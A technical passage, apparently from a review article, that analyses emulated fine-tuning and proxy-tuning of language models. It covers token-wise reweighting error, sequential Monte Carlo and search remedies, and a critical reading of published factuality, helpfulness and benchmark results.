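$$\pi^{N}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi^{M}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{M}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \tilde{\pi}(y \mid x)\,\prod_{t} Z_t$$

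For the answer "A, C" this is 0.25 × 1 × 0.36 = 0.09, as in the table. The two procedures give the same probabilities only if the product of normalisers is the same for every answer.

Each normaliser is the average of the small pair's ratio, weighted by the large base model's probabilities. If the small base model is used instead of the large one, its probabilities cancel the ratio's denominator at each step, as they do for whole answers. Every normaliser is then exactly one, and reweighting tokens gives the same result as reweighting answers. With a larger base model, the normaliser is below one where that model gives more probability than the small one to tokens that fine-tuning made less likely, and above one where it gives more to tokens that fine-tuning made more likely.

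A normaliser slightly different from 1 can matter in a long answer. If a 300-token answer has a normaliser of 0.99 at every step and another has a normaliser of 1, the product of the first answer's normalisers is about 0.05. The token-by-token procedure would overstate the first answer's probability relative to the second by a factor of about twenty.

### Does the delta already look ahead?

Mitchell and colleagues briefly note, as a possible justification, that a similar step-by-step approximation arises in research that treats people's preferences as evidence of advantage rather than reward. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how its expected total reward compares with that of the best action available at that point, assuming the best decisions afterwards. The advantage already accounts for future rewards, so an agent that knows the advantages doesn't need to plan.

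*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this. If the highest available score is zero in every situation, always choosing the action with the highest score is optimal. True advantages meet this condition because they measure how much worse each action is than the best one, so the best action scores zero. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge behaviour by how far it departs from good decisions, so a model trained on people's comparisons may learn advantages even if its developers call the result a reward.

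Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) connected this idea to language models in *From r to Q*. They analysed DPO token by token and found that the ratio at each step has the form

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, and $s'$ is the text with that token added. The value $V^*$ measures how much reward the best policy can expect from that point on, after paying the KL penalty. A token can therefore get a high score because it earns reward itself or because it leads to a promising position.

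Another test used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a summary of a post about a job offer, with the salary changed from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The DPO-trained model's ratio identified the incorrect tokens and changed little elsewhere, although training had only compared whole summaries. This is only one example, but it supports the idea that a delta can score each step.

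$V^*$ depends on the reference model because it includes the KL penalty, which measures distance from a particular base model. A value function for one base model may not suit another, since whether a token is worth choosing depends on which model will continue from it. This is a difficulty for EFT, where the delta contains the small base model's value function but the large base model writes the rest of the answer.

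In the example, with β at 1 and all the reward at the end, the value for the small base model is the logarithm of its average ratio. After A this is log(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.8) = log 1 = 0, the same as after B. For the large base model, the value is log 0.36, or −1.02, after A and still 0 after B. The correct adjustment for A relative to B is therefore −1.02, but the small pair's delta gives 0.

The advantage interpretation explains why reweighting one token at a time is exact when the delta is applied to its own base model, but it doesn't justify applying the delta to a different base model. Rafailov and colleagues describe proxy-tuning as reweighting a base model by the small pair's advantage. This describes the arithmetic correctly, but the advantage is still the one for the small base model.

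Which formula imitates fine-tuning better can depend on how the models are fine-tuned. Suppose that developers fine-tune both sizes of model on demonstrations, half of which begin with A, and that 90% of those continue with D. Two models that learned this perfectly would both begin with A half the time, whatever the large model wrote after A before fine-tuning. The token-by-token formula gives A the correct 50%, whereas the whole-answer formula gives it 26.5%. Both formulas wrongly give D only 50% after A. If fine-tuning instead maximised a reward on complete answers with a KL penalty, and the small pair's delta recovered that reward, 26.5% would be correct for A. Supervised fine-tuning needn't behave as if it had that objective.

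### How large the error is in real models

No published paper seems to have measured this error for EFT or proxy-tuning. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, which studies products of language models without a division. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were likely under both. They generated 200 completions and scored each both by multiplying and normalising at every token and by multiplying the probabilities of the complete strings.

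The token-by-token scores gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Many continuations of either prompt can begin with "a", so the word gets a high score at the first step, even though few of the continuations that begin with it suit both prompts. Chan and colleagues then compared both sets of scores with GPT-2's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-string scores and 0.090, indistinguishable from zero, for the token-by-token scores.

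That difference is large, but EFT's error is probably smaller. In a plain product of two distributions, the normaliser is low whenever the distributions spread their probability over many tokens or disagree about which tokens are likely. EFT's normaliser differs from one only where the two base models disagree about tokens that fine-tuning made more or less likely. Mitchell and colleagues found that up-scaling needs to change the small fine-tuned model's predictions at only a small fraction of positions, which suggests that most normalisers are close to one. To find out how much they matter, someone would still need to multiply them over whole answers.

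### Sequential Monte Carlo

The program computes every normaliser anyway, so it can put them back as weights. In sequential Monte Carlo, it writes several answers in parallel, with each partial answer called a particle. It extends each particle by the token-by-token rule and multiplies its weight by the normaliser for that step. When the weights become too uneven, it draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their weights, so that promising answers are copied and poor ones tend to disappear.

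With ten particles in the two-token example, about five would begin with A and five with B. At the second step, the A particles each get a weight of 0.36 and the B particles each keep a weight of 1. The A particles then have 1.8 of the total weight of 6.8, which is the correct 26.5%. In general, the result approaches the whole-answer distribution as the number of particles grows. The weights have to come from log-probabilities, because a sum computed from raw logits also includes the three models' normalisers, which vary between partial answers.

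Chan and colleagues used ten particles to combine pairs of prompts or models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as database queries and arithmetic problems. When they multiplied the probabilities, accuracy was usually higher when the approximation to the whole-string distribution was closer.

In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) found almost no benefit from adding a sequential Monte Carlo correction. Their method has a model reason about a problem several times and then write one answer whose tokens are likely given every attempt, which again means multiplying probabilities at each step. They tested the correction with eight particles on programming problems. It redrew its particles 2.74 times per problem on average, so the weights did become uneven. But of 62 pairs of programs written with and without the correction, 41 were identical,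 15 differed only in variable names or imports, and the other six followed the same logic.

The two results may differ because Arzhantsev and colleagues multiplied predictions made after the model had reasoned about the problem, when little remained to decide except how to write the code. Choosing a different variable name usually doesn't change the answer, whereas opening with "a" rather than "Carl" commits the model to a different one. EFT on open-ended questions could resemble either case.

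A more exact method can produce worse text. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the common practice of sampling only from the most likely tokens, which, like EFT, normalises at each step. Their versions that normalise over whole texts performed worse than the ordinary ones in most settings. Their target distribution differed from EFT's, but the result is a reason to test whether a correction helps.

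### Learned value functions and search

Another remedy is to train a model to predict the look-ahead factor from a partial answer. In the example, it would learn to predict −1.02 after A and 0 after B, and the program would add these numbers to the log-probabilities before drawing the first token. This value function would have to be learned for the large base model, because the small pair's own value function caused the error. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that learning a value function from scratch can be as difficult as fine-tuning a large language model, which would remove much of the reason for using EFT.

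Their own method searches over continuations without training anything. The large model extends each of several partial answers in several ways by a few tokens. The method scores each result by the small pair's delta, summed over the whole answer so far, then keeps the highest-scoring ones and repeats. A typical setting keeps four partial answers and tries four five-token extensions of each. Because the small models only score text, they can use a different vocabulary from the large model, and the method doesn't need access to the large model's probabilities.

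This lets the program abandon an opening that turns out badly, but it searches for the highest score instead of sampling from the EFT distribution. The result stays close to the large model only because the program draws a limited number of samples from it. In the two-token example, the highest-scoring answer is "A, D". Drawing sixteen complete answers from the large base model and keeping the best would give "A, D" 56% of the time, compared with 13.2% under the exact formula.

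Zhou and colleagues compared their search with EFT, using a small GPT-2 pair to steer larger GPT-2 models. EFT did better at making film reviews positive, after they had chosen the best strength for the delta, but the search did clearly better at summarising Reddit posts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a positive review mostly needs individual word changes, such as "love" for "hate", while a summary needs changes across longer stretches of text. That would fit an error caused by a lack of look-ahead. However, the search also had sixteen candidates at each stage, while EFT drew a single answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Choosing the best of sixteen complete answers did worse than the search on summaries, so extra samples alone don't account for the search's lead.

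They also used pairs of 7-billion-parameter models to steer models that had already been fine-tuned. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers against its own. With one pair, the search raised the win rate of Llama 3 70B Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small fine-tuned model in that pair won only about 10% of its comparisons. EFT's results were mostly between those of the small and large models.

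Searching harder for a high implicit reward can make answers worse. Rafailov and colleagues searched for a DPO-trained model's most probable summaries, which their theory treats as a search for reward. Keeping five partial summaries instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%, but keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate.

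## Does factuality come from pre-training and helpfulness from fine-tuning?

Mitchell and colleagues developed EFT to test the popular view that a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, a view nobody had tested extensively. From experiments on models from 2023, they concluded that a larger base model mainly makes answers more factual, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mainly makes them more helpful. The average scores fit this conclusion, but one of them masks two very bad results. Using the scores to infer where a model's knowledge comes from also requires assumptions that are open to doubt.

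### Two sizes, four combinations

Two sizes of model give four combinations of base model and behaviour delta: the small fine-tuned model, the large fine-tuned model, up-scaling and down-scaling. Mitchell and colleagues generated answers from all four at a temperature of 1.

They did this with three families of models. For Llama 2, they used base and chat models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. For Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, they used models with 7 and 180 billion. For the first generation of Llama, they used base models with 7 and 65 billion parameters and Vicuna models with 7 and 33 billion, because nobody had released a larger Vicuna. Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The chat models in the other two families had only supervised fine-tuning on conversations with chatbots.

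The prompts came from two collections, with 256 from each. Anthropic-HH is a set of conversations that the AI company Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. It has everyday requests, such as for film recommendations or help with home repairs. ELI5 has questions about science, history and politics from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The ELI5 questions are harder and depend more on facts.

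GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judged every answer. For helpfulness, it estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. For factuality, it counted the factual errors. Mitchell and colleagues then put each result on a scale between the two fine-tuned models:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s - s_{\text{small}}}{s_{\text{large}} - s_{\text{small}}}$$

Here $s$ is the score of the mixed combination, and the other two scores are those of the small and large fine-tuned models. If the small model made 0.9 errors per answer, the large one 0.5 and the combination 0.6, the gap closed would be 0.75. A value of 0 means the combination matched the small fine-tuned model, and a negative value means it did worse.

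### What the scores were

On average, up-scaling closed 0.67 of the gap in factuality and 0.30 of the gap in helpfulness, while down-scaling closed 0.31 of the factuality gap and 0.73 of the helpfulness gap. The values for each family and set of prompts are less uniform.

| Models and prompts | Factuality, up-scaling | Factuality, down-scaling | Helpfulness, up-scaling | Helpfulness, down-scaling |
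|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, Anthropic-HH | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2, Anthropic-HH | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Falcon, Anthropic-HH | 0.58 | −2.39 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Llama 1, ELI5 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, ELI5 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Falcon, ELI5 | 0.58 | −1.53 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Published average | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Down-scaling did better than up-scaling on helpfulness in all six comparisons, usually by a wide margin. Up-scaling did better on factuality in five of the six. The exception is Llama 1 on ELI5, where down-scaling closed 0.79 of the gap and up-scaling only 0.43. This is awkward for the claim that factuality comes from pre-training, because ELI5 is the collection that depends more on a model's knowledge. Averaged over both collections, Llama 1's factuality scores are close, at 0.60 for up-scaling and 0.55 for down-scaling.

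The Llama 1 comparison is also flawed because its large fine-tuned model has 33 billion parameters, while its large base model has 65 billion. Up-scaling therefore used a base model about twice the size of the one Vicuna was fine-tuned from, which should have made a high factuality score easier to reach. Down-scaling needs a large base model to divide the large Vicuna by, and Mitchell and colleagues list only the 65-billion-parameter one. If they used it, the ratio mixed the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of halving the model's size, so it was not strictly a behaviour delta.

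Closing 0.4 of the gap between the small and large chat models may also change the answers only slightly. For Llama 2 on ELI5, a separate chart shows both models' helpfulness between 75 and 82 out of 100, and their errors between 0.5 and 0.9 per answer. The 0.40 of the helpfulness gap that up-scaling closes is therefore less than three points. If errors occurred at random at a rate of 0.7 per answer, the averages of two equally good models over 256 answers would typically differ by about 0.07, nearly a fifth of the largest error gap consistent with the chart. So the difference between 0.64 and 0.34 for Llama 2 on ELI5 is suggestive, but a difference of 0.1 would mean little.

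### The Falcon scores

The down-scaled Falcon models made more factual errors than the small fine-tuned Falcon model did alone. The score of −2.39 means the increase was 2.39 times as large as the reduction in errors from the small fine-tuned model to the large one. For example, if the small model had made 0.8 errors per answer and the large one 0.6, the down-scaled models would have made about 1.3.

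The six down-scaling values for factuality add up to −2.08, which gives an average of about −0.35, but the published average is 0.31. That figure comes out only if both Falcon values count as zero. Leaving Falcon out gives 0.46. The zeros are an inference from the arithmetic, because Mitchell and colleagues do not mention replacing negative values when they describe the average.

An average of −0.35 would strengthen the case for pre-training, because it would mean that a large delta on a small base model makes answers less factual overall. An average of 0.46 would weaken it, because the larger delta alone would close almost half of the factuality gap. The 0.46 average seems more informative because it excludes the Falcon runs, which differed from the others in a way that may have spoiled them.

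Down-scaling needs two large models in memory at once. At 16 bits per parameter, the usual precision, the two 180-billion-parameter Falcon models need 720 gigabytes. The first version of Mitchell and colleagues' paper reports that the models did not fit on eight A100 processors, so the researchers ran both in 8-bit precision, which rounds the numbers in the model more coarsely. Up-scaling needed only one large model, the base model, so they ran it at 16 bits. They warn that the rounding probably had some effect on text quality.

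Rounding is a plausible cause because the behaviour delta is a difference between two models' log-probabilities, and the models' rounding errors may not cancel. But rounding does not explain why the same answers scored well on helpfulness, where down-scaled Falcon closed 0.67 and 0.64 of the gap, in line with the other families. If rounding had badly damaged the text, a very critical user should have been dissatisfied with it.

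Another explanation is that the large pair's delta led the small base model to give detailed answers without the knowledge to get the details right. A judge asked about satisfaction could rate such answers highly even if they contained many errors. The effect would be worst for Falcon, because its large model has about 26 times as many parameters as its small one, compared with ten times for Llama 2. Running the Llama 2 down-scaling in 8-bit precision would be a simple test of how much the rounding matters.

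### How good a judge was GPT-4?

Mitchell and colleagues checked GPT-4's factual judgements against those of paid crowdworkers. They took 100 ELI5 questions with answers from Falcon-40B-instruct, which they chose because GPT-4 found about one error for every two of its answers. They reduced each judgement to whether the answer contained any error. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed on 61% of the answers, not much better than the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin.

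They then examined 30 of the disagreements themselves and judged GPT-4 right in 77% of them (standard error 7.8 percentage points). This suggests that the low agreement was mostly due to crowdworkers' mistakes. If GPT-4 and the crowdworkers made their mistakes independently, the figures imply that GPT-4 was right about 86% of the time and the crowdworkers about 65%. If they tended to miss the same errors, GPT-4's accuracy was lower.

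But the check covers only one model, which was not in the main experiment, and it tests a yes-or-no judgement, whereas the experiment used a count. Mitchell and colleagues did no similar check of the helpfulness scores. They also don't say whether they knew which verdict was GPT-4's when they decided which was right.

A consistent bias in the judge would matter more than random mistakes, which tend to average out over 256 answers. GPT-4's instructions could cause such a bias. The prompt for counting errors contains the answer but not the question, so a true statement that doesn't answer the question counts as error-free. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955" would get a perfect factuality score as a reply to "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" A short or vague answer also has fewer chances to be wrong than a detailed one, and Mitchell and colleagues do not report how long the answers were.

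The two scores also overlap. Someone who wants to repair a boiler will not be fully satisfied with incorrect instructions, so GPT-4 should have lowered its helpfulness estimate when it detected an error. The experiment therefore compares two related measures, neither of which isolates knowledge or behaviour.

### From scores to stages of training

The conclusion that factuality comes from pre-training and helpfulness from fine-tuning follows from the scores if one accepts three premises:

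1. The base model's log-probabilities carry the knowledge.
2. The behaviour delta carries only behaviour.
3. Changing the size of one part leaves the contribution of the other as it was.

The first two treat Mitchell and colleagues' labels for the terms of their formula as claims about what those terms contain. The last is implicit in describing the method as a way to scale the two parts independently.

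### Does the base model carry the knowledge?

Up-scaling changes only the base model, and it reduced factual errors in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that a larger base model helps make answers more accurate. Results that don't depend on GPT-4 also support this. In *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024), researchers fine-tuned two models of different sizes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, then scored 33.7, and Llama 2, with 7 billion, scored 52.1. The two base models differ in more than size, but fine-tuning on the same task did not bring the weaker one up to the level of the stronger.

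However, besides supplying facts, the base log-probabilities determine how well the model writes, reasons and follows a pattern in the text, any of which could reduce errors. The four combinations don't include the large base model by itself, so we can't separate these effects or tell how much of the up-scaled model's factuality the base model would have shown without the delta.

Mitchell and colleagues did test the large base model alone on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The small Llama 2 chat model solved 12.8% of them, the 70-billion-parameter base model 20.7% and the up-scaled combination 22.0%. The base model therefore achieved most of the improvement over the small chat model without any fine-tuning. Programming problems suit a base model unusually well because each one is the beginning of a program to complete. On ELI5 questions, the base model would probably wander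 off the subject, like the untuned models described earlier, which would make its answers hard to compare with the others.

The missing condition matters even more for helpfulness. Every combination in the experiment includes some fine-tuning, so the scores compare fine-tuning a small model with fine-tuning a large one, not a fine-tuned model with an untuned one. A helpfulness score of 0.73 for down-scaling means that replacing the small pair with the large pair produced 73% of the difference between two fine-tuned models. It does not mean that 73% of a model's helpfulness comes from fine-tuning.

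Having learned a fact is also different from being able to produce it when asked. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models given identical training on the same new facts differed in how well they retrieved them, depending on how they had earlier learned to respond to particular forms of request. The experiments used artificial facts, and the effect may differ in larger models. If it does occur in ordinary models, a correct answer can depend on pre-training to learn the fact and on fine-tuning to retrieve it, so it can't be attributed to either stage alone.

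*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives some support to this view. Across many models, the best scores of fine-tuned models rose steadily with pre-training compute, while the scores of base models often did not when compared across model families. More pre-training evidently helps, but its benefits show more reliably after fine-tuning.

### Does the delta carry only behaviour?

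The down-scaling results are evidence against this premise. Down-scaling keeps the small base model and replaces only the delta, so if the delta affected only helpfulness, the gain in factuality should have been near zero. In the four Llama comparisons, the gain was 0.31 to 0.79 of the gap.

This could happen in two ways. The large pair's delta might raise the probability of correct facts that the large model learned, or became better at retrieving, through fine-tuning. Or it might contain habits that reduce errors without adding knowledge, such as leaving out doubtful details. The delta would contain knowledge only in the first case, but in both cases factuality would come partly from fine-tuning.

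A cleaner way to look for such habits is to hold the base model fixed and vary the fine-tuning. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) does this with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, comparing the versions released after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The DPO version made more claims that the reference material supported, but also refused more often. The reinforcement learning version had an even higher share of supported claims. Pre-training cannot explain these differences, because all three versions share it.

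The same paper tests supervised fine-tuning on answers that match the base model's existing knowledge. Applied to the OLMo 3 base model, this method produced a higher share of supported claims than any of the three released versions, with a similar number of supported claims. The model became more factual because it made fewer unsupported claims.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *KnowRL* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model when the steps of its reasoning agree with a source of knowledge. Factual reliability improved on every dataset, including a Chinese one, although the source was mainly English. The paper attributes this to the model learning a general habit of checking its claims and recognising the limits of its knowledge, which seems more likely than the model memorising English facts and recalling them in Chinese.

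Even if the delta contains only behaviour, these results conflict with the claim that factuality comes entirely from pre-training. Whether a model keeps to what it knows is a matter of behaviour, and this determines a large part of any factuality score.

Fine-tuning also changes what a model can recall, sometimes for the worse. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sorts facts by whether the base model already knew them. It keeps some of the facts the model knew well out of the training data, so that a loss of accuracy on them measures damage to existing knowledge. Training on unknown facts caused models to forget known ones. EFT would pass this loss on to the large base model.

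*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counted these changes question by question. A question counts as forgetting if the model answered it correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards, and as a gain if the opposite happened. Fine-tuning a base model produced moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic, and low to moderate forgetting. An average score can therefore stay the same while the delta changes many individual answers in both directions.

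Harmon's gains may not be new abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes distinguishing methods that more reliably produce behaviours the base model could already reach, which it calls elicitation, from methods that let the model reach new ones. The distinction depends on the training signal and on where the candidate answers come from, so knowing that a change happened in fine-tuning is not enough to tell which occurred. The delta measures how much a probability changed, not whether fine-tuning drew out a fact or taught it.

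### Does changing one part leave the other as it was?

If the base model and the delta made separate contributions, the improvements from replacing each one alone should add up to the improvement from replacing both. The fractions of the gap closed by up-scaling and by down-scaling should then sum to about 1.

For helpfulness, the contributions add up to roughly 1. The six sums range from 0.92 to 1.22, and the averages add up to 1.03. For factuality, the published averages add up to 0.98, but only because the Falcon failures are counted as zero. With the actual values, the sum is about 0.33. The four Llama sums range from 0.98 to 1.44, while the Falcon sums are −1.81 on Anthropic-HH and −0.95 on ELI5. So the parts behaved as roughly separate contributions to helpfulness in every model family, but to factuality only in some of the Llama comparisons.

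Even where the sums come to 1, the large pair's delta does not measure fine-tuning alone, because the large model's pre-training affects what fine-tuning can teach it. A 70-billion-parameter model may learn to explain a tax rule clearly because it already has the necessary concepts, while a 7-billion-parameter model given the same examples may learn only the layout of a clear explanation. Mitchell and colleagues would count the difference as an effect of scaling up fine-tuning, although larger-scale pre-training made it possible. They varied the size of the fine-tuned model but did not separately vary the amount of fine-tuning data.

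*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) provides direct evidence that what a base model knows affects what it learns. It followed models as they learned to match biomedical terms with their catalogue numbers. For terms describing the signs of disease, a model learned a pair faster and more completely if pre-training had left some trace of that pair, even if the model could not yet give the number reliably. So two base models with different traces will end up with different deltas after the same training. Latent knowledge did not appear to protect against forgetting. The main safeguard was continued exposure to the fact during training.

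*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) suggests why fine-tuning a model on facts it barely knows could make it worse at answering questions about other facts. A model can answer a factual question by recalling what it memorised, or by a shortcut that produces something plausible for that type of question. Fine-tuning on barely known facts strengthens the shortcut, which can then override what the model memorised about other facts. In the experiments, training on the better-known half of the facts gave higher scores than training on the lesser-known half, by 7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 6% and 4% on two sets of questions about people, places and other named things.

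A large model can usually recall more of the facts in a given set of fine-tuning examples than a small one can, so the same examples could train the large model to recall and the small one to guess. In up-scaling, the small pair's delta would then make the large base model somewhat more likely to guess, which would reduce the benefit of its knowledge. In down-scaling, the delta would come from a model that could recall the answers but be applied to a base model that could not. This could explain the Falcon result, although Mitchell and colleagues did not test it.

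The premise that the delta is independent of the base model is therefore the weakest of the three. It may hold well enough for the form of an answer, since small and large models can probably both learn to answer a question directly. It is least likely to hold for facts that only the larger model knows.

### Later models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the four-way experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest later work is *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), whose method doesn't require the models to share a vocabulary. It applies the delta of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair to the 8-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3.1. The combination consistently did better than either the large base model or the small fine-tuned model alone, and the paper presents this as a way to separate the quality of a base model from that of a fine-tuning recipe.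 It tests the large base model by itself, which Mitchell and colleagues did not, but it doesn't test down-scaling, so it can't show whether pre-training or fine-tuning contributes more to factuality or to helpfulness.

The results from 2023 may not carry over to other models or tasks. Two of the three original families had only supervised fine-tuning, and the OLMo 3 comparison shows that later stages can change factuality. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, the difference between base and fine-tuned models also varies with the task, so a split found in everyday requests and ELI5 questions may look different in mathematics.

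A new experiment could test whether supervised fine-tuning contributes mostly to helpfulness while reinforcement learning contributes more to factuality. The original experiment could not separate their effects because it used a single delta. Researchers could take the OLMo versions from successive stages of fine-tuning, compute a delta for each stage, and apply each delta to a smaller and a larger base model.

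## How close a reweighted large model comes to a fine-tuned one

Mitchell and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score their combinations. Liu and colleagues instead used established benchmarks, where many questions have a known right answer. They reported their results in 2024, using the Llama 2 models from 2023. Researchers have since tried the same arithmetic on reasoning models and image generators, with results ranging from close imitation to no transfer.

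### Llama 2 steered by a 7-billion-parameter pair

Liu and colleagues took the behaviour delta between the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models and added it to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models. They used four benchmarks, all scored as percentages. AlpacaFarm has open-ended instructions, and its score is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. GSM has arithmetic word problems. ToxiGen tests whether a model will continue a list of hateful statements, so a lower score is better. TruthfulQA has questions that invite a common misconception, and the models either chose from a list of answers or wrote their own.

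| Model | AlpacaFarm | GSM | ToxiGen (lower is better) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B base | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B chat | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
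| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

With proxy-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter base model went from winning 4% of its AlpacaFarm comparisons to winning 88%, and it stopped producing toxic text. Liu and colleagues report that, averaged over the five columns, proxy-tuning closed 91.1% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13 billion parameters and 88.1% at 70 billion.

### The starting point decides the percentage

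Those averages measure the gap from the large base model. Mitchell and colleagues measured it from the small fine-tuned model, which is a much harder standard because the small model already does most of what the benchmarks test. On GSM at 70 billion parameters, proxy-tuning raised the base model's score from 9.6 to 32.0, which closed 53% of the gap to the chat model's 51.8. Measured from the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which scores 23.0 by itself, it closed only 31%.

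| Benchmark, 70B model | Gap closed from the 70B base model | Gap closed from the 7B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 97% | 70% |
| GSM | 53% | 31% |
| ToxiGen | 100% | No gap to close |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 121% | No gap to close |

On two of the benchmarks, the small chat model has no gap to close with the 70-billion-parameter chat model. It already produces no toxic text, and its written answers on TruthfulQA score higher than the larger model's.

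On its own, the 7-billion-parameter chat model closes about 76% of the gap between the 70-billion base and chat models on average. Proxy-tuning closes about 87%, calculated from the same rounded scores, so running the large model added about 11 percentage points. When the large model had 13 billion parameters, running it added about 5 points.

Measuring from the large base model shows how much proxy-tuning improves it, which is useful to someone who can't fine-tune that model. But proxy-tuning also requires the small chat model, which that person could use alone. Measuring from the small model therefore helps them judge whether adding the large one is worth the trouble. On arithmetic, proxy-tuning still falls about 20 points short of direct fine-tuning.

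The GSM scores also suggest a reason for the shortfall. The delta raised the 13-billion model's score by 19.8 points and the 70-billion model's by 22.4, while direct fine-tuning raised them by 25.8 and 42.2. The 70-billion model gained much more from its own fine-tuning than from the 7-billion model's delta, as one would expect if a model with more pre-training can learn more from the same examples.

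### More truthful than the fine-tuned model

Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning produced more truthful written answers on TruthfulQA than direct fine-tuning did. At 70 billion parameters, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the directly fine-tuned chat model and 60.0% for the base model. The proxy-tuned model's answers were informative slightly less often than the chat model's (92.8% compared with 93.8%).

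The loss of information matters because a refusal counts as true but uninformative, so a model could get a perfect score for truth by refusing every question. At 70 billion parameters, refusals can explain only a little of proxy-tuning's advantage, because its share of answers that were both true and informative was still 5.5 points higher than the chat model's. At 13 billion, proxy-tuning gave 3.2 points more true answers than the chat model but 1.6 points fewer informative ones. Its lead in answers that were both true and informative was 1.6 points, about half its lead in true answers.

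Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage what it learned in pre-training, and that reweighting its output may preserve more of that knowledge. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA provides evidence against this, because the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 59.2 and the chat model scored 68.3. If the proxy-tuned model had kept more knowledge, it would probably also be better at picking the true answer from a list.

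Overcorrection could produce the same pattern. A delta that corrects the small model's misconceptions may make a larger model dispute questions more than its own fine-tuning would. This helps on TruthfulQA, where many questions are misleading, but would be a disadvantage on ordinary questions with correct premises.

### Tuning for a single task

Trivia is a better test of whether reweighting preserves knowledge, because the questions aren't designed to mislead. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models of all three sizes on 88,000 questions from TriviaQA, and separately on 7,500 problems from GSM. They then used each 7-billion-parameter model's delta to steer the larger base models. For code, they used a ready-made 7-billion-parameter model from Meta's Code Llama family and tested on CodexEval (another name for HumanEval) and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems from a programmers'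 forum. A code problem counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts works.

| Test | 7B tuned | 13B base | 13B proxy-tuned | 13B tuned | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 36.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM | 40.6 | 6.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| CodexEval | 68.9 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 | 53.6 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

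On trivia, the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model came within half a point of the directly tuned one. It closed 95% of the gap between the small tuned model and the directly tuned large one, the paper's best result by this stricter measure. This fits the idea that the large base model supplies the facts while the delta supplies the habit of answering with a name or a date. It is not evidence that reweighting preserves facts better than direct tuning, since the directly tuned model still scored slightly higher. The 13-billion-parameter result is puzzling, because proxy-tuning improved on the small tuned model by only 0.1 points, while direct tuning improved on it by 3.7.

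On arithmetic, proxy-tuning closed 49% of the gap between the small tuned model and the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model. The delta carried over only part of the problem-solving skill, but it carried over the solution format almost perfectly. At least 99.7% of the proxy-tuned solutions put the final answer after four hash symbols, as the GSM training solutions do and an untuned model hardly ever would.

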